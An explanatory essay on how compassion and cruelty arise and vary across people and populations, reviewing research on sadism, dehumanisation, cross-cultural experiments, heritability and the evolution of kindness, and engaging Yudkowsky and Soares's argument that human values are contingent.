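### Pleasure in suffering

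Sadists enjoy other people's pain, whereas psychopaths may only be indifferent to it. The psychologist Victor Nell argued in 2006 that this enjoyment comes from hunting. A predator's meal follows the struggle, blood and cries of its prey, so selection could have made predators find them exciting. Nell thought humans inherited this excitement and later found social uses for it, such as punishment, displays of power and entertainment in the Roman arena.

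Predators usually do best to kill quickly, before the prey escapes or injures them, whereas if Nell were right, we would expect them to seek signs of suffering. In cats, the brain circuits for hunting are also partly distinct from those for angry attack, and a hunting cat is quiet and shows little sign of rage. Hunting also doesn't explain why torturers humiliate their victims and demand confessions, since hunters don't try to humiliate their prey.

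Humiliation makes more sense if the pleasure people take in it is a by-product of competition for status and of revenge, since in both the other person's distress is a sign of success. Male mice will work for the chance to attack an intruder, but they worked less for it when Maria Couppis and Craig Kennedy (2008) blocked dopamine in a part of the brain involved in reward. Tania Singer and colleagues (2006) scanned people's brains while they watched others receive painful shocks. When the person in pain had cheated in an earlier game, men showed less of the usual empathic response and more activity in areas linked to reward.

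The pleasure people evolved to take in defeating rivals and cheats could extend to hurting innocent victims, especially in people with little compassion to restrain it. Erin Buckels and colleagues (2013) found that people who scored high on a sadism questionnaire would do a boring task for the chance to blast an innocent opponent with noise. People with other callous traits would blast the opponent when it was easy, but wouldn't do the task to get the chance. This by-product account fits the evidence better than Nell's, although neither explains why only some people become sadists.

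### How compassion is switched off

Most people who take part in atrocities are neither psychopaths nor sadists. Their compassion depends on circumstances, as one would expect if selection favoured care only where it usually helped the carer's genes. Other animals' treatment of the young can also change abruptly. *Killing behaviors in rodents* reports that virgin female mice usually ignore or care for strange pups, but more than half attacked them after as little as three hours without food. Nearly all female rats that have never given birth kill strange pups, whereas almost no mothers do.

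Whether people act cruelly depends partly on what they believe about the victim. In 1975, Albert Bandura and colleagues asked students to punish groups of strangers with what the students thought were electric shocks. Students who overheard an experimenter describe a group as animals chose stronger shocks than those who heard a neutral or favourable description. Students also chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility for the decision with others.

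Dehumanisation, or treating people as less than human, is common in wartime propaganda. Some philosophers doubt that it explains the worst cruelty, because people who degrade and taunt their victims seem to recognise that they are human. Tage Rai and colleagues (2017) found evidence that its effect depends on the motive for harm. Dehumanising victims made people more willing to harm them for money, but no more willing to harm them as a deserved punishment. Someone who hurts others for gain has to overcome compassion, which is easier if the victim seems like a thing or an animal. Someone taking revenge wants the victim to understand the punishment and suffer from it, which requires a human mind.

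## How much do compassion and cruelty vary between populations, and why?

If circumstances can switch off compassion, people who live in different circumstances should differ in how they treat one another. Researchers have looked for such differences with surveys, economic games, staged events in public places and homicide records. Each method has limitations. In surveys, people may misjudge themselves or tell an interviewer what sounds good. A game played for a small sum is a poor guide to what someone would do in a famine. Homicide records usually leave out killings by armies and governments, such as those in the Holocaust.

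### Surveys of altruism and revenge

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports the broadest survey, which covers about 80,000 people in 76 countries with about 90% of the world's population. Participants rated how willing they were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return, and said how much they would donate of an unexpected 1,000 euros, or a comparable local sum. They also said whether they would take revenge for very unjust treatment, even if doing so left them worse off. The researchers chose these questions because, in an earlier study, the answers predicted behaviour in experiments with real money.

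The difference in average altruism was statistically significant in 80% of all pairs of countries. But most of the variation was between people in the same country. Differences between countries accounted for only 12.3% of the variation in altruism, 8.2% in trust and 7.0% in willingness to punish or take revenge.

To see what 12.3% means, we can compare a country whose average altruism is one standard deviation above the typical country's with a country one standard deviation below. If scores in both follow a bell curve, a random person from the less altruistic country will be more altruistic than a random person from the more altruistic one about 30% of the time.

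The survey also gives reason not to rank countries on a single scale from kind to cruel. Countries with high average altruism tended to score high on returning favours (a correlation of 0.71), but altruism was almost unrelated to vengefulness (−0.13). Average altruism did not simply rise with wealth, either. It was highest in the group made up of the United States, Canada and Australia and lowest in eastern Europe, but western Europe scored below both Asia and the Middle East.

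These figures depend on which questions are asked. When Falk and colleagues compared their altruism scores with a World Values Survey question about doing good for society, the two correlated at only 0.20 across 35 countries. Careless answers exaggerate the share of variation within countries, because they largely cancel out in a country's average but not in one person's score. National habits of answering, such as avoiding the ends of a scale, can exaggerate the differences between countries.

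### Lost wallets

Field experiments don't rely on people's descriptions of themselves. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reported on one in which research assistants handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets across 355 cities in 40 countries. An assistant would give a transparent wallet to an employee at a bank, hotel, museum, post office or public office, say they had found it in the street, and leave in a hurry. Each wallet contained the owner's business cards and a shopping list. Most also held a key, and some held the local equivalent of $13.45.

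Employees emailed the owners of about 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. Neither the public nor a sample of leading economists had predicted this increase, which appeared in 38 of the 40 countries. In Britain, Poland and the United States, the researchers also used some wallets without the key, which was valuable only to the owner. Employees were 9.2 percentage points less likely to report these wallets, so concern for the owner was part of their motive. People also said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

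The average reporting rate ranged from 14% in the lowest country to 76% in the highest. This is compatible with the survey's result, although the difference looks much larger. If the 40 countries were spread evenly between these extremes, country would account for only about 13% of the variation in whether an employee reported a particular wallet.

China came last in the experiment. In *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated it there and also checked whether employees had kept the wallets safe. According to NetEase's *中国人诚信度排名垫底?*, a Chinese news report, 27.4% of the owners received an email, but the researchers recovered 77.8% of the wallets. Whether people email a stranger evidently depends on more than honesty. Yang and colleagues linked safekeeping to collectivism, but Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn, three of the original researchers,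 replied that this link disappears once an error in the statistical analysis is corrected. That correction doesn't change the gap between emailing and safekeeping.

### Games with and without punishment

Economic games let researchers give people in different places the same choice. Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, tested 1,120 students in 16 cities. Students played in groups of four, and each received 20 tokens per round to keep or put into a shared project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it returned 1.6 to the group but left the contributor 0.6 worse off. The groups played ten rounds this way and ten in which students could, after seeing the contributions, spend one token to deduct three from another member.

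Without punishment, average contributions ranged from 4.9 tokens in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen. With punishment, they ranged from 5.7 in Athens to 18 in Boston. Most cities differed little in how much students punished people who had contributed less than they had. The cities differed much more in how often students punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. This was rare in Boston and Melbourne but common in Muscat and Athens, and cities with more of it had lower contributions (a correlation of −0.90).

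| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Melbourne's students were the least generous of all in one version of the game and more generous than Muscat's in the other, so a ranking of cities by generosity depends on the rules. Punishing generous people may often be revenge. Students who had lost tokens to punishment in one round were more likely to punish generous members in the next, and generous members were the most likely to have punished them.

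Students are an unusual sample, and all these cities belong to large modern economies. Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported in 2001 on ultimatum games played in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and small farmers. In the game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. The average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people often rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts the receiver in debt.

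Most such comparisons use one or two sites per society, which makes it easy to mistake a local difference for a cultural one. Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace (2011) ran a similar cooperation game in 16 villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of central India. The villages differed about as much as separate societies had in earlier studies. Part of the variation was associated with people's ages and the size of their social networks.

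### Courts, kin, markets and gods

Herrmann and colleagues found that students punished generous people more in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people more readily excused tax evasion and fare-dodging. Where courts are unreliable, people may be used to taking revenge themselves. But countries with reliable courts differ from others in many ways, so a better test compares people who differ mainly in their institutions.

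The Kuba Kingdom, in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, had courts, police and taxes from the 17th century, while closely related people just outside it had no such state. Sara Lowes and colleagues (2017) gave descendants of both groups a chance to cheat for money, and those whose ancestors had lived in the kingdom cheated more. This suggests that good institutions don't always make people more honest. The researchers suggest that parents put less effort into teaching honesty when a state enforces it.

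Enforcement can nevertheless quickly override the habits people bring from their home countries. Diplomats at the United Nations in New York could once ignore parking fines, and Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) found that those from more corrupt countries left more fines unpaid. In 2002 the city began taking away offenders' diplomatic number plates, and unpaid violations fell by about 98%.

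Kinship may affect whom people care about. Jonathan Schulz and colleagues (2019) found that people trust strangers less and are more loyal to their own group in populations with a long history of cousin marriage and close-knit clans. They trace part of the difference to the medieval Western Church, which weakened large kin groups by banning marriage between cousins. The evidence is correlational and spans many centuries, so other changes could have contributed. In such studies, people who would lie in court to protect a friend score low on fairness to strangers, though they may lie out of strong attachment and not from a lack of compassion.

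Markets might teach people to deal fairly with strangers, or fair-minded groups may find it easier to trade. In Henrich's studies, people made more equal offers in societies that were more involved in trade, and in those where people gained more by working together. According to partner choice theory, people should also be kinder where they can easily leave old friends and find new ones. *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* tested this using answers to questions about charity membership, trust and the acceptability of cheating, and found no relationship.

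Religion can lead people to help more strangers, though often only those who share their religion. Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues (2016) asked 591 people in eight societies to divide coins between distant members of their religion and either themselves or people nearby. Those who believed their god knew about and punished wrongdoing gave more to the distant strangers. Similarly, Michal Bauer and colleagues (2016) reviewed studies from several countries and concluded that people who had experienced more wartime violence tended to be more cooperative afterwards, mostly towards their own group.

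### Does insecurity make people callous?

Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues (2025), in *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in "dark" personality across countries*, compared questionnaires from 1,791,542 people in 183 countries. They measured a general tendency to pursue one's own gain at other people's expense, for example by asking whether people agreed that "my own pleasure is all that matters". They also combined data on corruption, inequality, poverty and murder from 2000 to 2004 into an index of how harsh conditions in each country had been about 20 years earlier.

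People in harsher countries scored slightly higher on dark personality traits, and a separate sample of 144,576 people showed the same pattern across American states. *"Dark" personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* (University of Copenhagen, 2025) lists Indonesia and Mexico among the higher-scoring countries, and Denmark and New Zealand among the lower-scoring ones. The effects were small, and stronger among younger people (Dolan, 2025, *Dark personality traits flourish in these specific environments, huge new study reveals*).

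The word "explain" in the paper's title is too strong. The participants were volunteers who took a personality test online, and nobody knows how long they had lived in the country where they took it. Callous people can also cause corruption and violence. Measuring conditions 20 years earlier doesn't rule this out, because a country that was corrupt in 2000 had probably been corrupt for decades. Most people score in the lower half of the scale, so random answers raise a country's average. If people in poorer countries answered more carelessly, they would seem more callous than they are.

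Different hardships may also have different effects. PsyPost's *Scientists identify ecological factors that predict dark personality traits across 48 countries* suggests that manipulative behaviour may be less common where there is more disease, because people there depend more on their group and its rules.

An observer can easily mistake the effects of an emergency for a people's culture, as happened with the Ik of Uganda. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among them during a famine in the 1960s and described people who took food from the old and laughed at one another's suffering. He concluded that the Ik had abandoned kindness altogether. Cathryn Townsend and colleagues (2020) found that the Ik were about as generous in a sharing game as people elsewhere, and attributed what Turnbull had seen to starvation.

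### What heritability can and can't show

Some of the variation within populations is genetic. Researchers usually estimate how much by comparing identical twins, who share all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins' scores correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' at 0.3, the simplest method is to double the difference, which gives a heritability of 40%. This method assumes that both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings.

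Lior Abramson and colleagues (2020) combined many twin studies and estimated that 48% of the differences in emotional empathy (sharing others' feelings) were heritable, compared with 27% for cognitive empathy (understanding what others feel). Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman (2002) estimated the heritability of antisocial behaviour at 41%. They attributed 16% of the differences to surroundings that family members share, and the remaining 43% to experiences they don't share and measurement error. David Cesarini and colleagues (2009) found a lower heritability, about 20%, for donations in an experiment with Swedish twins.

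Heritability within populations doesn't imply that the differences between them are even partly genetic, as the geneticist Richard Lewontin explained in 1970. In his example, someone sows two handfuls of seed from the same genetically mixed sack, one in rich soil and the other in poor soil, and keeps conditions uniform within each plot. The plants might grow to between 90 and 110 centimetres in the rich plot and between 60 and 80 in the poor one. Heritability within each plot is 100%, because every plant there has the same soil, light and water. But the 30-centimetre gap between the plots' averages comes entirely from the soil, because both handfuls came from the same sack.

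If someone instead sowed two different varieties in identical soil, heritability within each plot would again be 100%, but the difference between the plots would be entirely genetic. So we can't infer from heritability within groups why the groups differ.

Human height is around 80% heritable in rich countries, but South Korean women born in 1996 were about 20 centimetres taller than those born a century earlier, mostly because of better food and health. If a highly heritable trait can change that much with little genetic change, so can empathy, which is less heritable.

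### Neighbours differ more in customs than in genes

Geneticists measure how distinct two groups are by F<sub>ST</sub>, the share of all variation that lies between them. The 12.3% figure for altruism across countries is the same kind of share. In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared genetic and cultural differences between neighbouring countries in this way, using answers to the World Values Survey for culture. Khan's *Unitary mindfulness in collective action* reports that the median cultural difference was over ten times the genetic one. Khan's figures imply medians of about 6.6% for culture and 0.3% for genes.

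These shares affect whether competition between groups can spread altruism. In the simplest model, it can do so only if the group's gain divided by the altruist's loss exceeds (1 − F<sub>ST</sub>)/F<sub>ST</sub>, which is about 14 with the cultural figure and 312 with the genetic one. A custom of helping could plausibly exceed 14, but hardly any act is valuable enough to exceed 312. Bell, Richerson and McElreath acknowledged that small ancestral groups may have differed more genetically than modern nations do, but doubted that this would raise the genetic figure to the level of the cultural one.

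Peoples without a state of their own show a similar pattern. For *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) interviewed 759 people from four groups of herders in northern Kenya who compete for water and pasture and sometimes raid one another. Differences between groups accounted for 9% to 22% of the variation in 49 social norms, depending on which two groups were compared. By comparison, in a study of 27 neighbouring groups in the Congo, differences between groups accounted for at most 0.2% of genetic variation.

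Handley and Mathew also described situations in which someone could help or harm a stranger, and asked what the person should do. People were less willing to help members of culturally distant groups. When the cultural difference rose from 5% to 15%, the predicted chance of endorsing help fell by nearly half. Cultural distance reduced willingness to help least when the stranger was in need, such as a hungry woman or an injured man on his way to hospital. People were least willing to trust a stranger to sell their cow and bring back the money. Alliances also mattered, and the Rendille were more willing to help the Samburu, on whose protection they depend, than to help another Rendille clan.

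Cultural distance need not have this effect. Beheim and Bell (2024) point out that the simple model assumes a fixed cost and a fixed benefit for each act of help. If the value of an act depends on how many others do it, larger differences between groups can hinder the spread of a useful custom.

The comparison with genes makes culture the more likely source of differences between neighbouring populations, but doesn't prove it. The survey answers reflect everything that affects how people respond, including income, danger and possibly genes. Populations that differ little genetically on average can still differ greatly in particular traits. Most genetic variation lies within populations, but skin colour varies mostly between them because selection favoured different shades at different latitudes. Showing that something similar happened with compassion would require evidence about the relevant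 genes.

### Why polygenic scores mislead across populations

Thousands of genetic variants affect most human behaviour, each by a tiny amount. Researchers find them by looking for variants that are more common in people with more of a trait. They then add up the estimated effects of all the variants a person carries to get a polygenic score. If one population has a higher average score for empathy than another, people might conclude that its members are naturally more empathic.

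That conclusion would be unsafe. The variants in a score are mostly markers that tend to be inherited along with the variant that has the effect, and the same marker can be inherited with different variants in different populations. Most studies have used people of European descent, and Alicia Martin and colleagues (2019) found that scores from such studies were about 4.5 times less accurate for people of African descent. In an earlier paper, Martin and colleagues (2017) found that scores for height predicted that west Africans would be much shorter than Europeans, though the two groups are about equally tall.

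A second problem is that ancestry is often correlated with upbringing. If people in one region eat better and also carry more copies of a harmless variant, researchers may wrongly conclude that the variant makes them taller. Each error can be tiny, but a score adds up thousands of them. Geneticists once thought they had strong evidence that selection had made northern Europeans taller than southern Europeans. In 2019 two teams, led by Jeremy Berg and Mashaal Sohail, repeated the analysis with data from a more uniform British sample, and most of the evidence disappeared. Behaviour is harder to study this way than height, because families and schools influence it more and it is harder to measure.

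Comparisons based on one or two genes are even weaker. *Genetic predictors of cultural values variation between societies* (Marcus and Cetin, 2023) reports that two variants of a gene involved in the brain's use of serotonin accounted for 23.6% of the differences in "monumentalism" across 53 countries, beyond what environmental factors explained. Monumentalism roughly means valuing pride and a fixed sense of self, which is not the same as compassion. The variants accounted for none of the differences in individualism. Neighbouring countries share ancestors, languages and religions, so many variants will correlate with many values without causing them. Richard Border and colleagues (2019) found no good support for earlier claims linking one of these variants to depression, even in very large samples.

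### What ancient DNA adds

Researchers can use ancient DNA to track how genetic variants became more or less common over time. Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues (2024) analysed DNA from 8,433 people who lived in Europe and western Asia over the past 14,000 years, along with 6,510 modern people. They found 347 places in the genome where selection had very probably acted. Many are linked to disease, diet or skin colour. Combinations of variants that are associated today with a lower risk of schizophrenia, higher scores on intelligence tests and more years of schooling also became more common.

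This work shows that human evolution continued after farming began, and it makes recent selection on behaviour plausible. But there were no schools 8,000 years ago, so selection can't have favoured the variants for their effect on schooling. They may have affected health, fertility or something else that no modern study measures. The study followed people in only one part of the world, so it can't show that selection acted differently elsewhere. It also didn't find that selection had made anyone kinder or crueller.

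### Changes too fast for genes

Historical change is a more direct test, because customs, unlike selection, can change a population within a generation. The criminologist Manuel Eisner collected estimates from European court and coroners' records. They suggest that killings fell from between 20 and 40 per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about one in the middle of the 20th century. The early figures are rough, since historians often have to guess the population, and many medieval victims would have survived with modern medicine. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a fall of more than 90%.

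Selection could in principle have contributed to a decline in murder that took 600 years, or about 20 generations. Murderers are rare extremes, so a small drop in the average tendency to kill can greatly reduce their number. If that tendency follows a bell curve and only people beyond a fixed point commit murder, the average has to fall by only 0.8 of a standard deviation for the murder rate to fall from 30 to 1 per 100,000. Peter Frost and Henry Harpending argued in 2015 that medieval and early modern courts caused part of such a shift by executing many violent young men before they had children.

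The arithmetic doesn't rule this out, but changes over shorter periods show that homicide rates can shift without genetic change. Homicide rose in much of western Europe from the 1960s to the early 1990s and then fell again, and selection can't reverse direction that quickly. New York City had 2,245 murders in 1990 and 292 in 2017, within a single generation. The usual explanations for the longer decline are that states began punishing wrongs that families had once avenged, and that men became less ready to fight over insults. Official cruelty also declined. Most European states abolished judicial torture between about 1750 and 1850, though several governments revived torture on a large scale in the 20th century.

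A troop of baboons in Kenya changed in this way without courts or laws. In the early 1980s its most aggressive males went each morning to fight a neighbouring troop for food at a tourist lodge's rubbish dump. They caught tuberculosis from infected meat there and died, leaving the females and the more peaceful males. Robert Sapolsky and Lisa Share reported in 2004 that the troop became calmer, with more grooming and fewer attacks on low-ranking males, who also showed fewer physical signs of stress.

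Young male baboons leave the troop they were born in, so by 1993 all the adult males had come from elsewhere. They behaved much as the peaceful survivors had, though they were not the survivors' sons. Sapolsky and Share suspect that the females were responsible, because they were attacked less often and were quicker to groom and mate with newcomers. This is one troop, and nobody can repeat the epidemic. Still, the turnover of males makes a genetic explanation unlikely, and it shows that a species known for aggression can keep up a gentler way of life after the males who began it have gone.

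### Moral inclusiveness as a response to conditions

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that selection can favour a capacity to develop in different ways, depending on conditions. Some water fleas, for example, grow protective spines only if they detect chemicals from predators, which saves energy when they don't. Buchanan and Powell use this argument, along with evidence of rapid change, to challenge the common view that if morality evolved to help groups compete, we should expect people to care only about their own group. On that view, the abolition of slavery, human rights and laws against cruelty to animals would be fragile exceptions to human nature.

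On their account, people become suspicious of outsiders when they see signs of the dangers that strangers once posed, such as infection, raids and competition for scarce food. Where people are safe and prosperous and can trade with strangers under reliable rules, they can care about more of them. These conditions make inclusiveness possible, but people still have to argue and campaign for it. The theory also predicts that inclusiveness will shrink if conditions get worse, or if leaders persuade people that they have. That would explain why propaganda so often compares minorities to vermin or disease.

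The theory fits Europe's history and the experience of the Ik better than a fixed tribal morality does. The evidence for a specific evolved switch is weaker, because people who simply learn from experience whom to trust would also become warier in dangerous places. Prosperity has also often gone together with cruelty, as when British and American merchants grew rich from slavery.

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of AI, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky give accidents of history a larger role. They argue that abolition owed much to the Christian belief that God made all people and gave them equal standing, and they doubt that humanity would have reached the same view by every route. Christians also defended slavery, and enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves by force, so the belief was neither sufficient nor the only cause. But general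 conditions such as prosperity can't by themselves explain why abolition came when and where it did.

### Would an engineer worry about this diversity?

Yudkowsky and Soares also write that the variety of human values would be "a bad sign" if selection were an engineer trying to make a species that reliably pursued one outcome, because engineers want results they can predict and repeat. They doubt that more knowledge would resolve every moral disagreement, though they accept that it would resolve some. Legislators with very different politics, for example, agreed to restrict leaded petrol when it became clear that it was damaging children's brains.

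Much of this diversity may be a flexible response to conditions rather than random error. A thermostat that heats one house and cools another is working properly, though it would seem unreliable to someone who saw only its output. Similarly, the diplomats who started paying their parking fines in 2002 did so without any change in their underlying dispositions. If people have similar dispositions but respond to different surroundings, the variation between populations is a poor measure of how imprecisely selection shaped them.

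That reply works better for differences between populations than for differences within them. An engineer who wanted everyone to be compassionate would have reason to be dissatisfied with the variation within a population. Identical twins raised in the same home still differ in empathy and antisocial behaviour, and most of the measured variation in altruism is between people in the same country. Some of this variation is measurement error, and some comes from differences in income, family and experience, but some is genetic. Selection may even have preserved part of the genetic variation, as it would if callousness helped people reproduce only while it was rare.

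Flexibility doesn't fully reassure the engineer either. Yudkowsky and Soares want AI systems to behave acceptably "even as the inputs vary wildly", and human compassion doesn't meet that standard, since hunger, fear or an overheard insult can weaken it. But flexibility does make compassion somewhat predictable. An engineer who knew which conditions weakened it could test for them in advance and try to avoid them. If compassion instead varied randomly between individuals, the engineer would have to check each one.

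## Would evolution produce kindness again?

Nearly everyone has some compassion, though it varies with circumstances. Nobody can rerun human evolution to see whether compassion would appear again, but researchers can examine the steps that seem to have led to it and look for similar traits in other species. The answer may depend on the kind of kindness, since selection can readily favour concern for relatives and companions, but concern for strangers and other species is harder to explain.

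### The case that kindness was an accident

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that human kindness began with a shortcut for predicting other people. Our ancestors needed to predict who would support them and who would betray them, but brains are too complicated to work out from scratch. Because their brains were much alike, they could use their own to model another person's, by imagining that they had that person's knowledge and wishes. This imagining was not fully separate from their own feelings, which is why we wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe.

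Selection could then put the wince to use, as Yudkowsky explained in *Sympathetic Minds* (2009). A mother who hurts when her child hurts will try to help, and the same response would have helped people keep their allies.

Other species might have solved these problems without caring about anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens that became good at mathematics before they lived in large groups. Such aliens might favour relatives in exact proportion to relatedness and deal with everyone else through explicit agreements. In *niceness is unnatural*, Soares adds that a creature could earn trust through a record of honesty, or by having a mind that others can read. A species that did adopt its partners' aims might still differ from us in how patient it was or what kinds of cheating angered it, and we might not recognise the result as kindness.

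Yudkowsky and Soares think that concern for everyone also required a particular religious and cultural history. They would be "only saddened, not shocked" to learn that 1% of alien species cared about beings unlike themselves. In *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, they doubt that even rerunning primate evolution would reliably produce kindness.

### Does prediction explain shared feeling?

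There is good evidence that people use some of the same brain processes for their own pain and for other people's. Tania Singer and colleagues (2004) scanned women while either they or their partners received painful shocks. Areas linked to the unpleasantness of pain responded in both cases, while areas that register where and how strongly it hurts responded only to the women's own pain. This overlap alone doesn't show that the processes are the same, because one brain area may have several functions. But Markus Rütgen and colleagues (2015) found that a fake painkiller reduced both people's own pain and their empathy for another person's pain, and that a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids removed both effects.

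Yudkowsky's 2009 essay relied on mirror neurons, cells that are active both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. Burton (2013), in *A Skeptic Considers the Hype over Brain Cells Linked to Complex Behavior*, argues that these cells reveal much less about other people's intentions than some researchers claimed. The placebo result doesn't depend on mirror neurons.

People can also recognise feelings they have never had. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) tested 12 people who were born unable to feel pain. These participants judged pain from facial expressions about as well as other people did, but they underestimated it in videos that hid the victim's reactions. Using one's own brain as a model therefore helps in understanding other people, but ordinary learning can partly replace it.

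The order of events in the story is more doubtful. According to *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, rats become more sensitive to pain after seeing another rat shocked, and they will give up food to avoid shocking one. Rats don't have the tribal politics that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, so shared distress is probably much older than our ancestors' need to outguess rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that its roots may long predate primates.

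The essay on reward models goes further, proposing that empathy arises by default. A brain can't experience every situation, so it has to estimate how good or bad a new one is from its similarity to familiar ones. If the brain represents "I am hurt" and "she is hurt" in similar ways, some of the badness of the first will carry over to the second, even without selection for empathy. *Against empathy-by-default* disputes this, partly because seeing someone else get hurt is rarely followed by pain of one's own, so learning should gradually correct the estimate. Selection for parental care could have preserved empathy, but empathy would then depend on selection instead of arising by default.

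Shared feeling doesn't always lead to kindness, either. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed psychopathic offenders videos of hands being hurt or caressed. The offenders' brains responded less than other people's, but the difference shrank considerably when the researchers asked them to empathise. They seemed to have the capacity for empathy but not to use it spontaneously.

### Did universal concern need Christianity?

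The history of abolition supports Yudkowsky and Soares on the importance of religion. Nine of the 12 founders of the committee that began Britain's national campaign against the slave trade in 1787 were Quakers, a small Protestant movement. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up the trade as its sugar colonies declined, but Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the trade was still profitable. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that suppressing it cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for 60 years. They thought the religious campaigners were moved less by a belief in common humanity than by a wish to cleanse their own society of sin. If so, universalism mattered less than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose.

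Christians had also tolerated slavery for about 17 centuries before this campaign, and other traditions arrived at universal concern without Christianity. In China in the fifth century BC, Mozi taught that people should care about other families and states as they did about their own. Early Buddhists taught goodwill towards all living beings. Revolutionary France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 in the name of the rights of man, after the uprising in Haiti, though Napoleon restored it in 1802.

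Philosophers and religious teachers arrived at the idea of universal concern several times, while a mass movement strong enough to end slavery across much of the world seems to have arisen only once. The movement therefore looks more like an accident than the idea does. But everyone involved had a human brain, so we can't tell from this history whether another intelligent species would have had the idea.

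### The case that kindness was likely

The opposing argument is that selection can favour social animals that treat their partners well, wherever individuals meet repeatedly, remember how others behaved and choose their partners. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) compares this with the streamlined bodies that sharks and dolphins evolved separately. For example, she expects any social species to have a rule against killing members of one's own group, because groups without one would tend to die out. This claim is too strong, since many social species survive even though their members sometimes kill others in their group. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that repeated interactions favour some restraint and help.

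Whether evolution would produce kindness again depends largely on how many of its causes are necessary. Suppose there were five, such as long childhoods, shared feeling and the ability to choose one's friends, and each had an independent 30% chance of appearing in another intelligent species. If kindness required all five, about 0.24% of such species would be kind. If any one were enough, about 83% would be. Yudkowsky and Soares's long list of causes therefore makes kindness look improbable only if most of them are necessary. Parental care, reciprocity and reputation can each favour some help without the others, so some form of kindness seems likely to recur, though the particular human mixture may be rare.

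### What sixty societies praise

If cooperation produces morality, all human societies should approve of cooperating. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested this in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019) with seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, repaying favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. They read 3,460 paragraphs from an archive of anthropologists' writings on 60 societies around the world. They found 962 cases in which a paragraph indicated moral approval or disapproval of one of these behaviours, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a display of dominance.

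The writings recorded approval of respecting property in 54 societies and of helping family in 47, but of dividing things fairly in only nine. The other 51 may also have approved of fairness. Curry and colleagues found more of the seven values in societies that anthropologists had written more about, and they counted fairness only where dividing something settled or prevented a dispute.

The near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because just mentioning "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. The survey also covers what people praise, which may differ from what they do. Still, it is good evidence that the basic values of cooperation don't depend on one religion or culture. It can't show that another species would share them, because all 60 societies are human.

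The survey also doesn't show how people think outsiders should be treated. Under its coding guide, going to war to defend one's group and avenging a dead relative counted as cooperation, and respect for property meant not stealing "from your group at least". Curry and colleagues found plenty of praise for generosity but often had to leave it out, because they couldn't tell whether the generosity was towards relatives, friends or people in general. A society could therefore hold all seven values and still massacre its neighbours. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) found that people tended to judge wrongs less severely if they happened long ago or far away.

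In a published comment on the survey, the psychologist Paul Bloom suggested that a rule against hitting people might be closer to the core of morality than bravery or respect for property. Curry and colleagues replied that people approve of harm when it serves cooperation, as in punishment, and may consider it neutral in some conflicts between groups. If they are right, a morality based on cooperation could evolve again without any general objection to suffering.

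### Other species as repeated runs

Chimpanzees and bonobos, whose lineages separated less than two million years ago, share much of their biology but treat neighbouring groups differently. Chimpanzees raid them, whereas Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck (2023) found that bonobos from two groups at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo groomed one another, shared food and formed alliances.

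But bonobos are not gentle in every respect. Maud Mouginot and colleagues (2024) found that male bonobos at Kokolopori behaved aggressively 2.8 times as often as male chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania. The bonobos mostly fought other males one to one, while the chimpanzees more often attacked in groups and attacked females. Surbeck and colleagues (2025) found that female bonobos won about 61% of their conflicts with males, often by forming alliances. Jake Brooker and colleagues (2025) found that bonobos and chimpanzees in sanctuaries comforted distressed companions about equally often.

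The greater peace between bonobo groups may therefore result more from who forms alliances than from a kinder temperament. The difference between the two species also suggests that how animals treat outsiders can evolve quickly while how they comfort companions stays much the same. Both species may have inherited this comforting behaviour from a common ancestor, so they don't count as two independent cases of it.

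Cooperative breeders, species in which group members help parents raise their young, provide more independent evidence. Judith Burkart and colleagues (2014) gave 24 groups from 15 primate species, including human children, a device that let one individual deliver food to the others without getting any itself. The more a species shared the care of infants, the more its members used the device to feed others. Marmosets and tamarins, South American monkeys whose lineage separated from ours about 40 million years ago, fed others more than chimpanzees did. Lisa Horn and colleagues (2016) found similar generosity in azure-winged magpies, which also breed cooperatively.

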